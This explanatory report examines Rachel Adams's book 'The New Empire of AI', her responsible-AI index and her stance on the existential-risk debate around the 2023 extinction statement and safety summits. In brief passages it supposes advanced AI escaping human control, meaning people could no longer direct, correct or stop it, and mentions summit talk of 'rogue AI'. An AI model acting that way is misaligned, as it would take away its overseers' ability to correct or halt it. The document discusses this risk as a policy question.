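# Rachel Adams's "The New Empire of AI" and its critique of the existential-risk agenda

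## Rachel Adams, her organisation and the debate the book entered

*The New Empire of AI: The Future of Global Inequality* is a book by Rachel Adams, a researcher on artificial intelligence (AI) policy who built her career in South Africa. Polity Press published it in November 2024. Adams argues that AI extends colonial patterns of power and that its chief danger is growing inequality. A year earlier, governments had begun meeting about the danger that very advanced AI might escape human control or even end humanity, and Adams is sceptical of how that fear came to set the international agenda. Her scepticism carries some weight because she helped to draft the African Union's AI strategy, has advised UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture) and runs the organisation behind a worldwide ranking of how governments handle AI. The disagreement can affect which harms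 governments spend money and staff on, and which countries get a say.

### From human rights law to AI policy

Adams studied English literature and philosophy at Royal Holloway in London for her first degree. She then took a master's in international human rights law and a doctorate in jurisprudence, the theory of law, at the University of Cape Town, according to *Rachel Adams*, her author page at Philosophy World Democracy. Her doctorate was on transparency and surveillance. She was still discussing transparency in a 2024 podcast interview about the book, Conflict Tipping's *The New Empire of AI with Dr Rachel Adams*, where she explained why AI systems are so opaque.

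The Conversation's *Rachel Adams* lists Adams as a senior researcher on civil and political rights at the South African Human Rights Commission from 2012 to 2016. She then spent five years at the Human Sciences Research Council before moving in 2021 to Research ICT Africa, a think tank on digital policy. She published *Transparency: New Trajectories in Law* in 2020 and was lead author of *Human Rights and the Fourth Industrial Revolution in South Africa*, published in 2021.

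At Research ICT Africa, Adams led two projects with Canadian public funding, the African Observatory on Responsible AI and an index of countries' performance on responsible AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Rachel Adams*, a profile from those years, also mentions a book in progress on the "imperial forces" at work in AI, so she probably took up the theme of empire before the quarrel over international summits.

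Adams and Fola Adeleke then founded the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank whose stated mission is to reduce the global inequalities that AI makes worse. The Center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) dates its founding to early 2024, though the Connected Life Summit's *Dr. Rachel Adams* gives 2023. The observatory and the index now belong to the Center. Observatory staff collect research on AI in Africa and teach short courses with South African universities. UNESCO also appointed them to lead assessments of how ready nine countries in southern and eastern Africa are to apply its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a set of principles that all 193 member states adopted in 2021.

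In 2024 Adams was co-lead drafter of the African Union's Continental AI Strategy. The World Economic Forum's *Rachel Adams* calls her "one of the lead drafters", so the strategy shouldn't be read as a statement of her own views. She has also sat on UNESCO's expert committee for putting its Recommendation into practice and on the Gates Foundation's AI Safety and Ethics Committee, according to *Rachel Adams*, a page from the audiobook publisher Tantor. She later took a post at the University of Cambridge.

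The Global Center on AI Governance gets some of its income from the companies whose power Adams criticises. It reported that in its first year it wrote a study of AI in Africa for Meta, the owner of Facebook, and it also took on work for the Gates Foundation. Public money, mostly Canadian and British, has funded the index, with an American grant for the first edition.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

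The index ranks countries by what their governments, and to a lesser extent their universities, charities and companies, do to protect people's rights as AI spreads. It does not count investment or technical ability. Adams explained the reasoning in a post for AI4D, a research programme on AI for development. Human rights law has standards that most states have accepted, and for social and economic rights it requires each state to make progress within its available resources. A ranking based on that principle ought to be fairer to poor countries than one that rewards wealth. According to the Paris Peace Forum, which supported the project, the team first tried the method in ten countries through eleven regional research hubs.

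The first full edition came out in June 2024 and covered 138 countries, 41 of them African. One researcher in each country answered a survey of 1,862 questions, 98 on each of 19 themes ranging from children's rights and gender equality to public procurement and technical safety. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024) explain the scoring in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*. On every theme, the researchers looked for government frameworks (laws, policies, strategies or guidelines), government action, and work by people outside government. Each of these three "pillars" got a mark from 0 to 100 on each theme, and the pillar's score was the average of those marks. The team then adjusted the pillar scores using World Bank and Freedom House figures on matters such as the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression, because laws have less effect where courts are weak. A country's final score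 was a weighted sum of its three adjusted pillar scores.

Two thirds of the countries scored 25 or less out of 100. *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024), from the Global Center on AI Governance, lists the Netherlands first, followed by Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Having an AI strategy was a poor indicator of whether a country gave people any protection. Of the 34 countries that scored between 25 and 50, 79% had a national strategy. Across all 138 countries, only 35 had any framework for redress when AI causes someone a loss or violates their rights. Thirty-three had a framework on workers' rights and AI, but only seven of those frameworks were enforceable laws.

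Adams and colleagues found that only 38 countries had taken steps on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI systems, and they called this "deeply concerning". The finding bears directly on the argument about existential risk, because governments lose marks in Adams's own index for neglecting technical safety. However, safety here means the everyday matter of whether a system is secure and works as it should, and none of the index's 19 themes deals with human extinction.

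Adams and colleagues had promised a new edition every year, with the second due in early 2025. It came out on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. It covers 135 countries and evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, and it distinguishes more sharply between the rules a country has adopted and those it carries out. It is unclear how much evidence the edition draws on, because the Global Center on AI Governance counted more than 68,000 data points in its press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, but more than 100,000 in its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

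Norway led the new ranking with about 75 points, and the United States dropped out of the top fifteen. The world average was roughly 35. Countries in the Global North averaged 55, and those in the Global South, which Adams prefers to call the "majority world" because most people live there, averaged 27. African countries averaged 22. The Global Center on AI Governance also reported that majority-world governments were catching up in how many of the index's topics their national frameworks covered. Their average rose from 2.5 to 4.7, an increase of 88%, while the Global North's rose from 8.2 to 11.1, or 35%. But the absolute gap grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4, and 78% of the majority world's framework cases were non-binding, against 42% in the North.

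In 2024 the Center complained that few governments were doing anything about AI safety. In 2026 safety and security was one of the fastest-growing areas of AI policy, but the Center objected that much of the new activity concerned technical safeguards. Only 49 countries had frameworks on AI-enabled misinformation and violence. In 35 countries the researchers found credible evidence that the government itself had misused AI.

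The index gives the case Adams makes in the book less support than its size suggests. Adams and colleagues say the first edition does not assess whether the AI systems in a country meet responsible standards, how good the laws and policies are in themselves, or what the big technology companies do. The last omission matters most here, because by "empire" Adams means a system of unequal power that states and companies run together, with or without territory, and the index covers only the state's part.

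The index also adjusts scores for rule of law and corruption. This is a sensible way to discount laws that nobody enforces, but it means that a country with weak institutions would score below a richer one with identical AI policies. Part of the first edition's gap between regions is therefore a gap in general governance that existed long before AI, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to judge countries by what their resources allow. As Adams and colleagues acknowledge, a government can also score low because its citizens hardly use AI, which gives it little reason to put AI first. The index does show, with evidence gathered by local researchers, that most people live under governments with few working protections. It doesn't measure how much harm AI does, so it cannot settle whether inequality is a bigger danger than catastrophe.

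### The extinction statement of May 2023

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale that may fall short of extinction. Humanity would probably recover from a pandemic that killed a hundred million people, for example. With AI, the existential worry usually involves loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct, correct or stop a system.

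On 30 May 2023 this worry moved to the centre of public debate. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and putting that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities signed too, but Meta's leaders did not.

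The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could easily sign it. One can infer from the signatures that many of those who knew the technology best, including some who were selling it, thought the risk deserved serious attention, but not how likely they thought it was. The organisers did not dismiss present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks and wanted governments to confront the threat to human existence as well.

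### The Bletchley Park summit

Five months later, on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first of what became known as the safety summits at Bletchley Park. Its subject was "frontier AI". In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries present defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with narrower systems that have similarly dangerous abilities. Because the definition moves with the technology, a frontier model of 2023 would not be one now.

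Four of the summit's five official objectives concerned frontier safety: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for countries to work together, measures for individual organisations to take, and joint research, including tests of what models can do. The fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, delegates discussed misuse, unexpected abilities, "rogue AI" and the effects of AI on society, including bias, lost jobs and inequality between countries. According to the summit's own account of the rogue AI discussion, the systems that existed in 2023 were "relatively easily controlled" and posed no existential risk.

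The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the hosts would invite only a small number of countries, academics, companies and civil society groups that had already done some thinking on the subject. About 150 people came. The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) named Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI among the companies. The official list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), included the Centre for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center, which work on extreme risks. It also included the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, better known for work on discrimination and corporate power, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

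Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. Unusually, China and the United States both joined. CSIS pointed out that nine of the countries belonged to none of the main groups in which richer states had been discussing AI. Those nine included Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the only African states to sign.

The declaration, which was not binding, is broader than its reputation. It opens with development, human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, all of which the signatories called "critically important". It then turns to frontier AI, where they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". However, the agenda for joint action at the end covers only frontier risk. The countries would build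 a common scientific understanding of that risk and develop policies to match.

On the second day, participating companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and a number of governments backed a plan for state-led tests before release. The countries also supported a report on the state of the science, which Bengio would chair, and Britain gave details of its new AI Safety Institute. South Korea and France would host the next meetings. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in ability "particularly pressing", and also wanted governments to tackle present harms with the same energy.

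Participants also noted that many developing countries lack the computing power and other means to build AI but will still feel its effects. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million collaboration called AI for Development to work with innovators and institutions across Africa. A British and Canadian funding programme of the same name later helped pay for the second edition of Adams's index.

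## The argument that AI extends colonial power, and how the book was received

The first chapter of Adams's *The New Empire of AI* (2024) opens well before the Bletchley Park summit, at the World Economic Forum's January 2016 meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, announced a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" with AI at its centre. Cyril Ramaphosa, then deputy president of South Africa, took the idea home and, after becoming president in 2018, set up a commission to plan the country's response. Adams remembers a boardroom of social scientists whose chief executive asked which of them could explain what AI was. To many of them, AI seemed remote from the country's immediate worries about food, housing and violence against women.

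In Adams's view, much the same happened across the majority world, where governments came under pressure to plan for a technology that companies elsewhere were building for profit. The rest of the book covers what goes into that technology, who has to live with the results and what might be done about it.

### The argument, chapter by chapter

In Chapter 1, which is about power, Adams names Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Alibaba as the companies guiding AI research, and argues that talk of benefits for all humanity hid their profit motive. After 2016, states entered what she calls an arms race for AI leadership, with China at its centre, and adopted protectionist policies. The companies gain a market and the leading states gain influence, while poorer countries get an agenda they did little to set. Some of their citizens also encounter AI at borders, where states use it to refuse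 people entry. Adams thinks such systems not only reflect racial bias but also help to produce racial difference.

Adams notes that South Africa's Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, has risen since 2018, and she takes this as evidence that the promise failed. It is weak evidence about the effects of AI, because the pandemic hit South Africa in the same years and having a presidential commission does not mean that the economy runs on AI. At most, the rise shows that the inclusive growth politicians had promised did not happen.

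Countries have to pay for a share of this power, and chapter 2 examines the economic side of the "AI divide", the gap between countries and people who gain from AI and those who do not or who are harmed by it. Adams gave figures on this divide in The Conversation's *AI in Africa* (2025). Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity. Only 32 countries host specialised AI data centres, and the United States and China account for over 90% of them. About 5% of Africans with AI skills have enough computing power and other resources for advanced research.

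Africa's share of investment is even smaller. Kraus reports in *AI risks making global inequality worse*, a newsletter from the campaign group ONE, that over 80% of private AI investment in 2024 went to the G7 group of rich democracies and 0.05% to Africa's 54 countries. Of more than 2,000 newly funded AI companies, nine were African. A country without its own computing power has to rent it, so foreign owners collect the fees and decide who gets access.

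Chapter 3 covers the minerals, electricity, water, cables and buildings that computing power depends on. Adams calls one section "The Battle for the Heart of Darkness", presumably after Joseph Conrad's novel about the ivory trade in the Congo. The Democratic Republic of Congo now mines most of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries. Countries that export minerals earn something from them, but the companies that turn them into chips and cloud services are better placed to keep the profits. Worn-out machines also cause harm as electronic waste, which Adams discussed on the Conflict Tipping podcast.

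AI also depends on human labour. Chapter 4, "The New Division of Labour", includes sections on informal work and workers' resistance. Before a company can sell a model, it needs people to label images, rate answers and filter out disturbing material, and it can hire them cheaply where jobs are scarce. In the Heavybit podcast *Ep. #11, Ghost Workers with Adio Dinika of DAIR Institute*, Dinika described Kenyan data workers on contracts of two weeks or a month, some of whom produced payslips for less than $2 an hour. In BehanBox's *Data work under Big Tech is a form of modern slavery* (2026), a data worker described reaching one firm's office by 5.30 in the morning, then hiding in the washroom in the evening to log on for another. The employer found out and dismissed the worker, who continued helping to form a labellers' association. Joan Kinyua is the founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers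 Association, which, according to the AI Now Institute, campaigns for recognition and fair treatment. The payslips are hard to dismiss, but these individual accounts can't establish what the average data worker earns.

Automation threatens other workers in the same countries, as Adams explains in *AI Is Bad News for the Global South* (Foreign Policy, 17 December 2024). Companies moved work to poor countries because labour there was cheap. Where a machine is cheaper still, the work returns to the rich country and the employer keeps the saving. Adams cites a World Bank estimate that generative AI puts up to 5% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean at risk of full automation, with women most exposed. She also warns that "much of the population" in poorer countries may be affected, but an estimate of at most 5% in one region cannot support that claim by itself.

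Poorer countries then buy back systems that their own people helped to build, and Adams questions whether those systems are fit for purpose in chapter 5, "Fit for What Purpose?" In the Foreign Policy article, she says that only 25% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, and that African women are 32% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Local developers must work at least twice as hard to make AI work for their own users, so the seller gets a new market while the buyer does the work of adapting the product.

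The chapter ends with biometrics, the identification of people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily features. A system that misidentifies people can shut them out of a service, and even one that works perfectly gives whoever runs it more power over everybody else.

Much of the misfit comes from language, the subject of chapter 6. Developers train their models mainly on English, and Adams wrote in 2024 that the output for people outside the West was often "useless, inaccurate, and biased". English speakers gain the most, and Adams is also concerned about the worldviews that come with a dominant language. Neema Iyer, founder of the Ugandan organisation Pollicy, counts neglect by online platforms as a form of "digital extractivism". Stanford HAI's *Digital Extractivism in Africa Mirrors Colonial Practices* gives the example of Ethiopia, where activists partly blamed violence after a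 murder on a platform's failings in the two most widely spoken languages.

Adams's verdict on language is two years old, a long time in AI, and would need checking for each language. Adams also gives examples of what local work can do. The Lacuna Fund has helped African researchers build more than 75 open datasets, and a Cape Town non-profit has made Zuzi, a chatbot that advises survivors of gender-based violence in several South African languages.

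Chapter 7, "The Way Out", covers the limits of AI ethics, what governments should do and the need for a different kind of leader. According to the publisher's summary of *The New Empire of AI*, Adams wants to halt AI's present unequal course, change the incentives behind it, and decentralise and "decouple" its production and use from wealthier nations. The more practical 2025 article in The Conversation calls for regional data centres and clusters of AI chips, data protection laws and shared regional pools of data, investment in African languages, teaching at every level, and stronger oversight, including an African AI safety institute. As a contrast, Adams points to Europe, which has pooled over $8 billion for shared computing. In an interview for UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism*, Adams also proposed treating AI infrastructure as a global commons.

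These remedies are in some tension. A regional data centre would make African researchers less dependent on foreign cloud companies, but its owners would still have to buy chips from abroad, probably from the same few firms. The centre might well be worth building, but it would fall far short of decoupling. Adams seems aware of the difficulty, since the 2025 article also tells African governments to insist on knowing who controls access.

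### What is old and what is new

Adams uses the word "empire" across all seven chapters, so it helps to separate the parts of her comparison. EthicsLab's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), an account of the book's launch at the University of Cape Town, describes both sides of the comparison. EthicsLab is a research group where Adams is an honorary associate, and the account mixes in its writers' own comments.

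Adams argues that AI continues several features of European empire. Colonisers justified their rule as a civilising mission, and AI's promoters say it will cure disease and end poverty. Empire took raw materials and labour and left the places that supplied them dependent, as the AI industry does now. Colonial officials sorted people into racial and administrative categories, and software now sorts them too. Empire was also always a partnership between governments and private capital. In Adams's account, today's version includes the contest between the United States and China, in which even warnings about existential risk play a part.

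This new form of colonial power does not require conquering territory. Control of data, computation and digital infrastructure can shape what a country's people see, whether they get a loan and what their government can afford to build. It is also more intimate than a colonial administration could be, because it reaches into people's everyday decisions and emotions. Countries are therefore divided into those that own computing power, training data and algorithms and those that have to ask for them.

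### Putting a price on the AI divide

Adams's best-known number comes from the accounting and consulting firm PwC. The Foreign Policy article by Adams cites the firm's 2017 forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and gives each region's share. In dollars, the shares come to:

| Region | Share | Gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| China, North America and Europe | 84% | about $13.2 trillion |
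| "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets" | 8% | about $1.3 trillion |
| Developed Asia | 6% | about $0.9 trillion |
| Latin America | 3% | about $0.5 trillion |

The shares add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding. China, North America and Europe get $10.50 for every dollar that goes to the group containing Africa.

Those three regions already produce roughly 70% of the world's output, so if they take 84% of the gains, inequality between regions grows, but by much less than it first appears. The forecast also doesn't give a separate figure for Africa, because PwC grouped the continent with Oceania, which includes Australia, and much of Asia. The regional totals don't show who owns the profits either.

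The forecast is weaker still because PwC made it five years before ChatGPT came out and had to guess what the technology would be, how fast firms would adopt it and what it would cost. PwC also sells advice on AI, which gives it a reason to predict large gains. Adams writes that the firm "boasted" of its number, yet she relies on it to show how the gains will be distributed. An advocate of AI could fairly object that she accepts PwC's account of who will benefit while doubting the growth it predicts.

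Adams handles a later estimate more carefully. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year, with the least growth in agriculture, Africa's largest sector. Adams points out that little information was available at the time about how AI might improve farming in poorer countries. She mentions an app that a Tanzanian researcher is building to advise farmers on crop diseases, yields and local markets. According to the article, such projects are still small.

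More recent evidence on use is mixed. Kenya "topped global charts" in a July report by the data firms DataReportal and Meltwater, according to the Pulitzer Center, apparently for its use of tools such as ChatGPT. Such charts usually cover only people who are already online, so they can overstate use in a country with patchy internet access. In South Africa, a 2025 survey from the Global Center on AI Governance, based on 3,095 interviews, found that around two thirds of people had a very limited grasp of what "AI" refers to. Together, the findings suggest that keen users and people who have barely heard of AI can live in the same region, or the same country, though neither finding amounts to a ranking of countries by use.

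The Kenyan case fits poorly with the claim that poorer countries will be left without AI. It fits better with another of Adams's warnings, repeated in Daily Maverick's *Africa must not only fuel the AI revolution, it must shape it* (2026), that Africans may become passive consumers of technology designed elsewhere. Kenyans can use AI as much as anyone while almost all the investment, data centres and profits stay abroad. The evidence of a divide is therefore strongest for ownership and control, and more mixed for access.

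### Is it an empire?

Much of what Adams describes could more plainly be called unequal trade, in which rich countries with capital get better terms than poor countries that supply minerals and cheap labour. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, judge AI by who benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a voice in setting standards and whether poorer countries build up their own capacity. Their framework identifies most of the same wrongs on grounds of distributive justice, without relying on the idea of empire. Nick Srnicek keeps the word "empire" in his book *Silicon Empires* (2025) but, according to Progressive Geographies' *Nick Srnicek, Silicon Empires* (2025), he looks for the cause in Big Tech companies' strategies for expanding their control of the AI value chain.

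Adams's best reply is that trade doesn't explain how governments use AI to rule people. When a government uses a system to decide who may cross a border or receive a benefit, the people it sorts haven't bought anything and can't choose another provider. Colonial history also explains why some countries had so little bargaining power. Her account therefore explains more than "unequal trade" does, but it applies more to biometrics and borders than to cobalt or cloud fees. Ethiopia escaped European rule apart from an Italian occupation in the 1930s and early 1940s, yet platforms neglected its languages too. Low advertising revenue probably explains that better than colonial history does.

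The use of force is a bigger difficulty for the comparison. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* draws on scholars who describe European colonialism as the violent capture of land as well as extraction and exploitation. AI companies don't seize land in that way, and governments can refuse their products in a way that colonies could not refuse a governor. At the launch, Adams also stressed that Europe's empires produced inequality deliberately, whereas AI companies mostly seem to produce it as a by-product of seeking profit. One reply is that the East India Company also sought profit. Another is that the freedom to refuse AI products matters little to a country that would then have to go without them. The comparison probably depends most on how much that freedom matters, which researchers could study by looking at what happens to countries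 that restrict data flows or reject a supplier.

China fits the argument only partly. As an exporter of technology, it behaves much as Adams would expect. *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) links China's $1 trillion Belt and Road programme to an aggressive build-up of digital infrastructure in Africa. Kritik Bakış's *AI Is Recreating a Colonial World Order* (2026) likewise places China beside Silicon Valley and Europe, above the Global South. But foreign empires once took concessions in China itself, and it has still become one of the two leading AI powers, so a colonial past does not fix a country's place. Adams can accept this, since an empire defined by what states and companies do now can have new members, but it weakens the claim of continuity with *European* empire.

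Rivalry between China and the United States also gives other countries some room to bargain. Aspen Digital's *AI Geopolitics Beyond the US-China Rivalry* describes governments choosing one, the other or a mixture of both, and mentions SEA-LION, a project that trains models on Southeast Asian languages. But that room may shrink. Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's New AI Action Plan Spells Trouble for the Global South* warns that developing countries could lose access to affordable Chinese technology without getting American cooperation in return. The *Short Anthropological Guide* notes that in the African countries where China has built, digital infrastructure strengthens local governments, which want the investment. A simple picture of empire and victim leaves out those governments' own aims. Adams could answer that colonial rulers also worked through local elites.

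Adams's claim that AI extends colonial power may be impossible to disprove if low AI use in Africa counts as being left behind and high use counts as dependence. Adams can avoid this problem by tying the claim to ownership and decision-making, which people can measure. The claim would be weaker if African and other majority-world firms took a growing share of investment and profit, if models worked well in local languages, and if governments could easily change or refuse suppliers. Some of this may already be happening. Kallot (2025), who runs the company Amini, expects the "real AI revolution" to unfold in cities such as Accra, São Paulo, Nairobi and Jakarta. Kallot bases this more on people and data than on money, and nine of the more than 2,000 companies newly funded in 2024 were African, which is a reason for doubt. For now the figures support Adams on concentration, but they don't settle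 whether "empire" is the right name for it.

### Reception

The book has received plenty of praise and very little criticism in print. Web searches found no signed review in an academic journal or newspaper, though some may exist. The closest is a sentence from The Parliament Magazine, which covers European Union politics. As quoted by the publisher, it says that Adams "paints a troubling picture" of AI as a new empire that could lock poorer societies into poverty, which summarizes the argument without judging it. *The New Empire of AI*, a short, undated note by amorehead on a personal website, is also mostly summary, and adds that the long-term outcome is still open.

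The publisher's page for *The New Empire of AI* carries three endorsements, which publishers collect to sell books. The Chinese science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan called it "incisive and alarming", Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria praised its attention to people outside the West, and Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research group Digital Futures Lab, called it a "must read". Marivate's university and Aneja's organisation have since worked with Adams's Global Center on AI Governance, according to the centre. That doesn't make the praise insincere, but none of the endorsements is a specialist's assessment of Adams's history or economics.

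Readers may confuse the book with Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which came out about six months later and drew far more attention, including a New York Times review by the law professor Tim Wu, quoted in Hendrix's *Decolonizing the Future* (2025). Hao, a journalist, investigates OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, while Adams, a policy scholar, writes about states as well as companies and starts from Africa. Both compare AI with colonial empire, and neither took the idea from the other's book. Hao said in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* that hers grew out of "AI Colonialism", a series for MIT Technology Review finished by mid-2022. *AI Empire*, a 2023 academic paper by Jasmina Tacheva and Srividya Ramasubramanian, traces the global AI order to racial capitalism and coloniality, among other roots, according to *Lighting The Way For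 Those Not Here* (2026).

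## What Adams says about existential risk and the safety summits

Adams has said very little in public about extinction and much more about inequality. The case that she is a critic of the existential-risk agenda rests mostly on one sentence that someone else wrote about her, along with her own remarks about who gets heard at international meetings.

### What Adams has said

According to EthicsLab, which co-hosted the book's launch in Cape Town in March 2025, Adams links worries about AI as "an existential threat to humankind" to the power struggle between the United States and China, and places claims about AI's possible harm in the context of both countries' attempts to control the technology. EthicsLab introduces this point with the words "perhaps more nefariously", and it is unclear whether that judgement is Adams's or the EthicsLab writer's.

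The paraphrase fits the book's first chapter, where Adams writes that the development of AI has "never been far from the jostling of nation states". But the chapter's opening pages don't mention extinction or Bletchley, and the contents list has no heading on existential risk or the summits, though a chapter could discuss them without a heading. The publisher's description calls growing inequality "the single biggest threat to the transformative potential of AI". That claim is about what might stop AI from doing good, so someone could accept it and still believe that AI might kill everyone.

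Adams's December 2024 article in Foreign Policy is entirely about inequality. Conflict Tipping doesn't list existential risk among the topics of its interview with her either. France 24 interviewed Adams at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, when the subject could easily have come up. Asked whether countries wanted global rules, she said that global governance was "particularly important" for dealing with malicious use and misinformation, and worried that global debates often reflect African voices and priorities poorly. She wanted the summits to draw attention to existing work in Africa, such as textbooks in local languages and apps for pregnant women.

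Adams made a similar argument to UN Geneva about the United Nations' plans for a scientific panel on AI and a "Global Dialogue" on AI governance, urging the UN to include indigenous perspectives and the general public. Web searches found no direct comment from Adams on the Bletchley summit, and no statement from her that existential risk is unreal or a distraction. Her organisation's 2025 definition of AI safety includes existential risks.

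*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a paper on AI and the Global South, goes further than Adams and accuses wealthy parties in the North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Adams might well agree.

Critics of the existential-risk agenda tend to make three claims together: that it serves rivalry between great powers, that it distracts from present harms, and that the people most exposed to AI had little say in it. Adams apparently believes that it serves rivalry, and she clearly believes that Africans have had too little say. The distraction argument comes mainly from other critics.

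### Rivalry between the United States and China

American technology companies make use of the rivalry with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of a full-page newspaper advertisement by Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. On the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang used it to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was a Chinese victory.

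In both cases, though, the threat is China, not AI itself, and Andreessen was arguing against safety regulation. A few weeks after Wang's advertisement, US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates at the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. People have often cited rivalry with China as a reason to dismiss existential risk from AI, which is nearly the opposite of what EthicsLab reports Adams as saying.

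Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fits her description better. He signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Current Affairs quotes him on the "existential imperative" of preventing the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead in AI. On this reasoning, the more dangerous the technology is, the more it matters that the right people, Anthropic among them, build it first. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes a recent warning from Anthropic seriously, but cautions against using it as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *Expert Comment* that the public funds and fuels a technology whose makers warn that it could be catastrophic, and should demand more in return than promises of economic growth.

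In 2026 fear of AI gave the United States and China something to negotiate about, whereas one would expect it to push them apart if it were mainly a weapon in their rivalry. After a summit in September the United States announced a joint dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while in China's account AI should remain "always under human control". The American treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

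These results are modest, and both governments may have had other reasons for talking. But the results still count against the idea that existential-risk talk simply serves the rivalry. During the Cold War, governments used the fear of nuclear war to justify larger arsenals, but it also led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline in 1963.

The talks do support Adams's broader concern about who controls AI. Two governments discussed how to keep the technology under human control, and everyone else had to rely on their press statements. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain should use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure global guardrails against loss of control, but concedes that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Most African governments have less influence than Britain. Even if relations between the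 two powers improved, other countries might have no more say.

Adams criticises the AI race, but in the opening of her book she takes for granted that there is one. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge, disputes that AI is a zero-sum arms race between two superpowers, so her language may need some revision.

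### The distraction argument

The distraction argument is that focusing on existential risk takes attention and resources away from present harms. The editors of Nature made this argument in 2023, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public risk assessment, uses that editorial as one of its main examples.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make a fuller case in *AI and the falling sky*, beginning with the people raising the alarm. Technology companies profit from AI, so they have a conflict of interest when they lead the debate about its ethics, and most of the powerful ones are in rich Western countries. They cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, of which more than a third came from the United States and Britain and none came from Africa or South America.

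The alarm also comes from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible, and from longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. Because there could be so many future people, concern for them can seem to justify sacrificing the interests of people alive now.

Jecker and colleagues argue that people give extinction too much weight because it grabs headlines, and there are no accident statistics to correct them, as there are for asteroid strikes. People neglect other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections, and benefits such as two new antibiotics that researchers found with AI. They also neglect harms already happening, some of which begin with missing data. The World Economic Forum estimated in 2018 that an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds. In Mozambique,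 where about 90% of people had no internet access, the average household generated none. Developers who rely on such data will learn almost nothing about Mozambicans.

Jecker and colleagues still want people to take existential risk seriously, but in proportion to the other dangers. They draw on African philosophy, in which past, present and future generations can belong to a single community. On that view, solidarity with people living now might strengthen concern for their descendants.

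All this explains why a distraction might happen, but the paper contains little evidence that it did. Jecker and colleagues cite a Nature survey of 1,600 scientists from 2023, the year of the extinction statement. Most worried about nearer problems, with 58% saying that AI tools can entrench bias and 55% that they make fraud easier, so extinction had evidently not captured their attention.

In a forum post from late 2023, someone who worked in AI governance looked for the effect in five places. The writer admitted to being closer to the existential-risk camp.

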